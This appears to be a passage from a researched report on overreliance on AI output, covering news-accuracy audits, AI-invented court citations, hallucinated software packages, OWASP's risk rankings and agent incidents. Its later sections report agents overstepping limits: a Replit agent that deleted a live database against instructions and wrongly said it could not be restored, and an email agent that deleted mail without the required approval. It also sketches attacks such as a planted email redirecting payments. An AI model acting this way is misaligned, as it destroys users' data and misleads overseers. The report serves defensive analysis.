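The 20 per cent figure comes closest to measuring wrong answers, and it includes outdated information as well as invented details, according to the EBU's press release. So more than half of the answers with a significant issue had no major accuracy problem. The difference is clearest in Gemini's results, where 76 per cent of answers had a significant issue, mostly because 72 per cent had a significant sourcing issue, as the EBU and BBC report. Each of the other assistants had significant sourcing issues in fewer than 25 per cent of its answers.

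Poor sourcing still matters for overreliance, because readers can use sources to check answers. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate. If nearly a third of real answers have seriously faulty sourcing, links will protect readers less in practice than they did in the experiment. A wrong attribution can also make a false claim more credible by crediting it to a broadcaster that never made it, much as Meta AI made a fraudster's number seem to have Meta's backing.

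The assistants seem to have improved. ASIS International, a security industry association, reports that the rate of significant issues fell from 51 per cent in a BBC test published in February 2025 to 37 per cent in the comparable part of the later study. The models have changed again since then, so the 2025 figures are not a reliable guide to today's assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the tests on a rolling basis.

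An audit of this kind measures how much faulty material reaches readers, but not whether they believe it. The auditors also sorted faults by type, such as an invented source or an overconfident tone, rather than by whether somebody had planted the error. Audits that look specifically for planted claims, such as NewsGuard's test of propaganda sites, don't measure whether readers believe the answers either.

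### Invented cases in court

Court filings record what a person did with a model's output. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 rulings on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October.

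One of the best-documented cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers were opposing an airline's attempt to have an injury claim dismissed. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. The first of the four steps in Rivlin's case is missing here, because nobody had planted a false claim for the model to pick up. The second step was ChatGPT's answer, which contained at least six non-existent decisions, with quotations. The lawyers accepted the decisions as real (the third step) and cited them to the court (the fourth).

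The airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations. The two lawyers stood by them and supplied what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those as well. Like Gaudreau, they relied on a chatbot to support what a chatbot had told them. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and making misleading statements after the problem came to light, and fined them and their firm $5,000. The fake decisions were detailed but failed to convince because the other side could look up whether the cases existed.

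Lawyers still file documents containing AI errors, despite three years of publicity about the problem. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing.

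Specialist legal tools do not remove the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal AI product, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others in which legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Lawyers may have more reason to trust such tools than a general chatbot, and so may check them less, but the rulings do not measure this.

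### What the court count leaves out

Of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's total, 885 involve people who were representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. Most entries do not identify the AI tool.

The number of recorded cases has grown steeply. Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers may be relying on AI without checking, but more are also using it, judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases he has missed. Social Science Space, in an analysis of cases up to December 2025, calls the increase an explosion. That is a fair description of the recorded cases, but their number is weak evidence of how often an individual lawyer fails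 to check.

The database includes a false citation only if its author missed it, someone else noticed it and it was important enough for a court to discuss. There is no count of all the filings that lawyers prepared with AI, so no one can calculate how often such filings contain false citations.

Courts are also unusually good at catching this kind of error, because a lawyer's opponent has a strong interest in finding mistakes and can easily check whether a case exists. Someone who calls a support number from a chatbot has no opponent checking the answer, and if the number belongs to a scammer, whoever answers will say it is genuine.

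### The Mount Shasta hikers

In some cases, a person clearly relied on a chatbot, but it is unclear whether the chatbot caused the harm. At the end of August 2026, three inexperienced hikers climbed Mount Shasta after planning the trip with Google's Gemini. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, they left their camp at 3 a.m. and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark, one injured a knee in a fall, and they spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them.

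The hikers told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and packing. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep" and said that Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less critical of the chatbot. He told Jefferson Public Radio that "it wasn't terrible information" and partly blamed the hikers' own bad decisions (*Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, 2026).

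The two views may not conflict. The hikers had planned an eight-hour ascent, and supplies for one long day would be far too little for two. More food would have made the night easier, but would not have got them off the summit by noon. Neither news account reproduces the conversation, so it is unclear whether Gemini mentioned the turnaround time or how sure it sounded. Meyers thinks AI can make inexperienced hikers overconfident, which is plausible, but this case cannot prove it.

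Meyers described two other visitors that year whose reliance is easier to judge. One had printed a "terrible" AI-generated map. The other was camping where camping is prohibited and told him that ChatGPT had said she could. A call to the ranger station would have corrected that false answer.

### How well this agrees with the laboratory

The court cases support the experiments' most basic finding, that people act on a model's plausible false answer without checking it. They also remove the objection that the experiments' participants had little to lose, since lawyers risk fines, suspension and their reputations. People were somewhat more careful in the laboratory when money was at stake, and Ryser and colleagues' participants said they check important answers, but high stakes and professional training have not prevented these filings.

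How often overreliance happens is much less certain. Shaw and Nave found that people who opened the chat followed wrong answers 73 per cent of the time. The share of employees who relied on unevaluated output was similar, at two thirds, but only by coincidence. The first figure is a share of wrong answers, while the second is a share of people, whose AI output may well have been mostly right.

The records match the experiments more closely on the effects of feedback. In Ryser and colleagues' study, some participants said they became more critical after noticing mistakes, like the students in Jones and colleagues' studies, but half of all participants reported no change in trust. People may also never notice a convincing falsehood.

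Claude's tendency to confirm users' suspicions also resembles the laboratory results on flattery and warmth. But in real conversations users choose the subject and often ask for agreement, so it is hard to tell how much the model changed their minds rather than confirming what they already believed.

None of these records can test whether confident wording amplifies a planted falsehood, because none compares the same falsehood in different words.

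### Frauds that these records would miss

Rivlin and Gaudreau both acted on a fraudster's phone number that an AI system had repeated or endorsed. Two cases cannot show how common this is, and the lack of similar cases in the four kinds of record does not show that they are rare, because none of the four would have picked up either man's case. The surveys did not cover fraud. A classifier could not have detected from the text of Gaudreau's chat that the number was false. The broadcasters asked about news, not help lines, and Charlotin collects fabrications that end up in court.

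Better evidence would have to start with the victims, who already report fraud to card companies and payment services. If these companies also asked where each victim had found the number, and kept a copy of the answer, they could compare losses from AI answers with losses from ordinary search results.

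## When the model acts on its own output: incident data and case reports

A traveller who gets a wrong phone number from a chatbot can still decide not to call it. If an agent books the shuttle and pays with a stored card, the traveller may see only a summary afterwards, such as "Shuttle booked with Royal Caribbean, deposit paid". Rivlin noticed an unfamiliar company name on the card charge, but a one-line summary gives a customer little reason to be suspicious. It looks correct because it is based on the same mistake as the payment.

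Removing the reader does not by itself greatly increase the damage, because readers catch fewer mistakes than one might hope. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who read a wrong answer followed it 73 per cent of the time. An agent that acted on all of those answers would have made 100 mistakes for every 73 that people made, or about 37 per cent more. The damage could increase further if the agent is able to do more, or takes more steps before anyone checks its work.

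Agents may not believe things as people do. Here, "false belief" means a false statement that an agent has read or written and treats as true in later steps.

### One false bank account

Excessive agency means giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too little review, so that it can do damage when it acts on false information. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term whether the false information came from a hallucination or from someone manipulating the model.

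Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads incoming invoices and lists the ones that are due. An email falsely claims that the firm's paper supplier has changed bank accounts, and the agent treats the claim as true.

The agent may have more functions than it needs. Its task is only to read invoices, but the accounting plug-in its developer chose can also edit supplier records. The agent updates the merchant's bank details, and the firm's next payment goes to the fraudster. If the plug-in could only read records, the agent's mistake would only put a wrong line in a list.

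An agent may also have too many permissions. Suppose it needs to edit records only to mark invoices as received, but it logs in with an administrator's account that can change every field for every supplier. It could then change the bank details too. A login that could edit only the "received" field would prevent this.

Too little review can do the same damage even when the agent has only the functions and permissions it needs. An agent that pays the firm's invoices must be able to send money. In this case, it sends $8,000 to the new account without anyone calling the merchant to ask about the change. A manager who must approve the payment will prevent the loss only by checking the account number against a source other than the agent's summary.

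As with phone numbers, an accidental error would probably have cost less. If the agent had misread a digit, the account would probably not have existed and the bank would have returned the money.

### Twenty steps

Agents usually work in steps, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. If each of 20 steps independently carries a 2 per cent chance of introducing a false belief, the chance that a run contains at least one is

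1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

or about one run in three. With 50 steps it is 64 per cent.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent may do well on familiar tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones, so that errors cluster. Suppose that nine tasks in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a 20 per cent risk at every step. The average risk per step is still 2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of runs contain a false belief. Nearly all the runs on the hard task contain at least one, with an average of four each.

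Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that wrongly records a folder as empty may delete it and then report that nothing was lost. Further errors make an affected run worse but don't increase the number of affected runs, because a run counts as affected from its first false belief. An agent may correct itself when a later step fails, so a false belief does not always lead to harm.

Checking each step lowers the figure. How much depends on how many false statements the check catches before the agent uses them in later steps.

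| Share of false beliefs caught at each step | Runs with at least one that gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

A single check at the end that caught 90 per cent of the affected runs would miss the rest, about 3 per cent of all runs, which is an equally low rate. But it would help only if someone could undo the agent's actions, because the agent has already acted by then.

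Checks also raise false alarms, which accumulate over the steps of a run in the same way. A check that wrongly stops 2 per cent of sound steps interrupts a third of the runs in which nothing was wrong.

The 90 per cent figure is optimistic for a check that relies on the same model or the same source. A second look at the fraudulent email would find the same account number. A developer also cannot rely on the agent to decide when to check. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models given a search tool to check their answers sometimes failed to search when their confidence was low and sometimes searched when it was high. It seems safer to require a check before every risky type of action, such as a payment, however confident the model is.

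### What OWASP counted

OWASP based its 2026 list of risks on both a vote of its members and a record of past incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because OWASP's leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

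In OWASP's LLM Top 10, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh. Unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs, rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary, calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list.

Misinformation had the widest gap between the two rankings: voters placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Invicti, is that when a model's confident output drives a tool, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". If that is right, security teams are underestimating the risk of models acting on their own errors.

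The weighting explains why misinformation still finished only seventh. If it came ninth in the vote and second in the data, for instance, its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. But OWASP must have used a finer measure than rank. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked about second in both, so averaging ranks would have given it about 2 and put it first, but it stayed second.

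### Would other databases give the same answer?

Where misinformation ranks among the categories depends heavily on the source of the records. Vulnerability databases contain reports of flaws in particular software products, which developers can fix. A database of harms is more likely to include a chatbot's false statement about someone or a lawyer's invented citation. Suppose misinformation makes up 2 per cent of vulnerability reports and 40 per cent of harm reports. If nine tenths of the records are vulnerability reports, misinformation accounts for 5.8 per cent of the total, and if half are, it accounts for 21 per cent. The category could move from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top without any change in how often models mislead people.

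The categories also overlap. Respan (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, says OWASP's misinformation category covers output that is wrong but credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. An agent that deletes files because of its own false output would fit under either misinformation or excessive agency, and the choice between them affects both categories' rankings.

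Some cases of excessive agency involve no false belief. Claw Times, a secondary source, describes a separate OWASP review that classified a breach of Mexican government agencies in late 2025 and early 2026 as excessive agency. The attackers used Claude and other AI tools to automate parts of the breach, which exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The danger came from people using a model for their own ends, so the rise of excessive agency does not measure how often agents act on mistakes.

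Defences against other attacks also affect incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to the effort teams put into stopping them. Suppose attackers attempt 10,000 prompt injections and defences stop 99 per cent, leaving 100 incidents, while 500 misinformation incidents occur with few defences in place. Misinformation then ranks higher, although prompt injection would be far more common if teams relaxed their defences.

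This explanation is plausible, but OWASP's figures cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if practitioners worried too much about injection. Telling the two explanations apart would require records of both failed and successful attempts. Successful deception is also easy to miss. A database might record that an agent leaked a file even though nobody had discovered that a false document prompted the leak.

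Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks misinformation appears so often in recorded incidents because wrong answers now feed directly into tools and code. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant invents a security flaw, files it as critical and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. This surely happens, but OWASP's misinformation category also includes false answers that only people read. The ranking does not separate these from answers that an agent acted on, or hallucinations from planted falsehoods. OWASP's data are therefore decent evidence that wrong output causes many recorded incidents, but they only weakly support the claim that agents have made it more harmful.

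### Software packages that don't exist

Invented software packages show more directly how an attacker can exploit a model's mistake. Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. This makes it easy to carry out the attack in OWASP's scenario, known as slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under a package name that models have invented.

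In a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7 per cent. Together the models produced 205,474 different invented names. The errors were also repeatable enough to exploit. When the researchers ran a sample of prompts ten times each, 43 per cent of the invented names came back every time.

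*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages named did not exist. The best commercial model in the earlier test had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so commercial models had hardly improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, far below the earlier average for open models.

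Churilov was careful with the most important check, whether a package name was really missing. He counted a name as absent only if two ways of querying the live registry both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also looked up when existing packages had first appeared. Earlier versions of his paper used old lists and counted some correct code as wrong, and fixing this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The corrected figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher. He ran GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting and the Claude models without extended reasoning, so stronger settings might give lower rates.

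All five models invented the same 104 package names. If the registry allows one of these names, a single malicious package using it could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160, which a criminal could easily afford.

### How often attackers have used the names

Attackers seem to have made little use of these invented names so far. Churilov found that people registered only about 1 per cent of them within six months. Part of his list had accidentally been public during that time, which gave him a natural experiment. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones, and the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points.

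If 4 per cent of suggested packages do not exist and people later register 1 per cent of those names, about 1 suggestion in 2,500 is for a package that somebody registered after the model invented its name. This assumes people are equally likely to register names the model invents often and names it invents rarely. Some of these packages will be harmless, so the share of suggestions that lead to malware should be smaller.

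Churilov found that someone published a malicious package under one of the invented names after his test, and that at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Neither finding shows that an attacker got the name from a model. Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages, and one could independently think of a plausible name that a model also generates. The findings also do not show whether anyone installed the malware because a model recommended it.

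An earlier test gives some idea of how many people might install a package whose name a model invented. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the company Lasso Security, noticed that models often generated instructions to install "huggingface-cli", a name for which no package existed. He registered a harmless package under that name and reported in 2024 that it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had included the name in the installation instructions for one of its projects. Some programmers may have guessed the name themselves, since it resembles that of a real tool, so not every download can be attributed to a model.

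In principle, this is a clear case of amplification. Malware under a name that nobody looks for harms almost no one, but a model that keeps recommending the name leads people to it. The attack depends on the hallucination, whereas the fraudster who deceived Rivlin could also have caught people through ordinary search results. It is less clear how much harm this has done, and few cases are known.

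### When the agent does the installing

A programmer who tries to install a package that does not exist gets an error message. Once an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error. A careful programmer might notice that the package is a week old and has hardly any users. An agent with permission to install packages may run the code at once, and the programmer may learn only that the task is finished.

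Looking up a package name in the registry is easy, but *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that this catches only unregistered names, so it misses a hallucinated name that an attacker has registered. A model asked to check the name may make the same mistake if it is similar to the model that suggested it. Classifiers that consider a package's number of maintainers, download frequency and similarity to known names should do better, since an attacker cannot quickly create a long history.

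Other remedies try to prevent invented names from appearing. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and others that retrains a model using the registry to check which names are real. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker can undermine the method by registering an invented name first, because the registry will then list the malicious package as genuine.

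The most dependable check is to let an agent install only packages that the company has reviewed. The agent then cannot install a week-old fake, however convincing its name. But programmers have to wait for someone to review each new package they need.

### A database, a folder and an inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was making an app with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

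The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. If he had relied on the agent's statement, a temporary loss might have become permanent. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This is not good evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible account of its mistake even if the account is false.

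A case later that month provides better evidence of a false belief. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On his Windows machine, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last.

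Every later step relied on the same false assumption that the new folder existed. Listing the contents of the parent folder would have shown that it was missing. That check would have been independent of the model because the answer would have come from the computer's file system.

Restrictions on what an agent may do can drop out of its input, just as facts can. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, it began deleting them without waiting, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. She thought the inbox had been too large for the model to take in at once. The program had shortened the conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait had been lost. The agent had worked well when she tried it earlier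 on a small test inbox.

All three accounts come mainly from the users, and people are more likely to publicise a spectacular failure than a small one, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are. They do show that an agent can do damage before its user notices. Nobody had planted a falsehood in any of these cases, but a manipulator could exploit the same weakness. Confident wording mattered mainly in Lemkin's case, and only after the deletion, when the agent gave him a wrong answer about restoring the data.

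### Limits that do not depend on the model

Hedges and coloured warnings work only if the model's confidence is low when its output is wrong. An agent whose login lacks permission to delete cannot delete anything, however high the model's confidence. This holds whether the model misread a document, a criminal wrote the document to deceive it, or the agent followed instructions hidden in the text.

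OWASP's 2026 list mainly advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that little breaks when the model is fooled. In a press release (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems "can access, decide and do".

For the firm with the false bank details, the developer could install a plug-in that only reads invoices, or give the agent a login that cannot touch bank details. OWASP also advises having the accounting system block forbidden changes, since an agent that has accepted a falsehood cannot reliably judge whether its next action is allowed. The 2026 list adds the claim-check-act pattern, which Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as requiring a check between writing a claim and acting on it. The agent would propose the new account number, and the payment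 would wait until a person or an automated check had confirmed it.

Making actions reversible helps when an agent acts on an error that earlier checks missed. A deleted file can go to a holding folder for 30 days, and an agent can work on a copy of a database. After Lemkin's loss, Replit announced it would separate test databases from live ones. But nobody can recall a leaked document, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. Limiting how many messages an agent can send per hour reduces this kind of damage but doesn't prevent it.

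According to ReversingLabs, OWASP says it now has evidence for limiting what agents can do. The incident data support the claim that systems go wrong often enough to need limits. They do not show how much limits help, because OWASP did not compare similar agents with and without them. Some benefits are clear without an experiment, since a program without a delete function cannot delete. Researchers still need to measure how many losses a company would avoid in practice and how much useful work it would give up.

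### What the limits cost

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues in the ReversingLabs article that restricting agents can make them less secure. He says an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own faults, and that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent improvises. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

He is right that approval does not scale well. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes 100 minutes, and by the end the person may be clicking without reading. Approving only the ten riskiest changes takes five minutes, and the person is more likely to look at them properly. This approach works only if the developer correctly predicts which changes are risky.

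His objection is weaker against limits on permissions. A developer can know that an agent with a read-only login will not change anything without predicting what else it will do. Quick feedback cannot replace those limits when the damage is instant and permanent. The feedback also has to come from somewhere other than the agent, as Lemkin's experience with the deleted database shows.

Permission limits also prevent some useful work. An assistant that can only read email cannot send a reply, so a company that wants replies has to accept some of the risk again. The limits do not help when the job itself requires the action that could do harm. An agent that pays suppliers has to be able to send money, so it can send money to a fraudster. A cap on each payment would limit the loss but would also hold up large, genuine invoices.

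For those payments the firm needs a check that the fraudster does not control, such as calling the merchant on the number in an old contract. A call that takes $5 worth of someone's time is worth making before an $8,000 payment to a new account if more than about 1 in 1,600 account changes is fraudulent. Calling before every routine payment to an account the firm has used for years would probably cost more than it saved.
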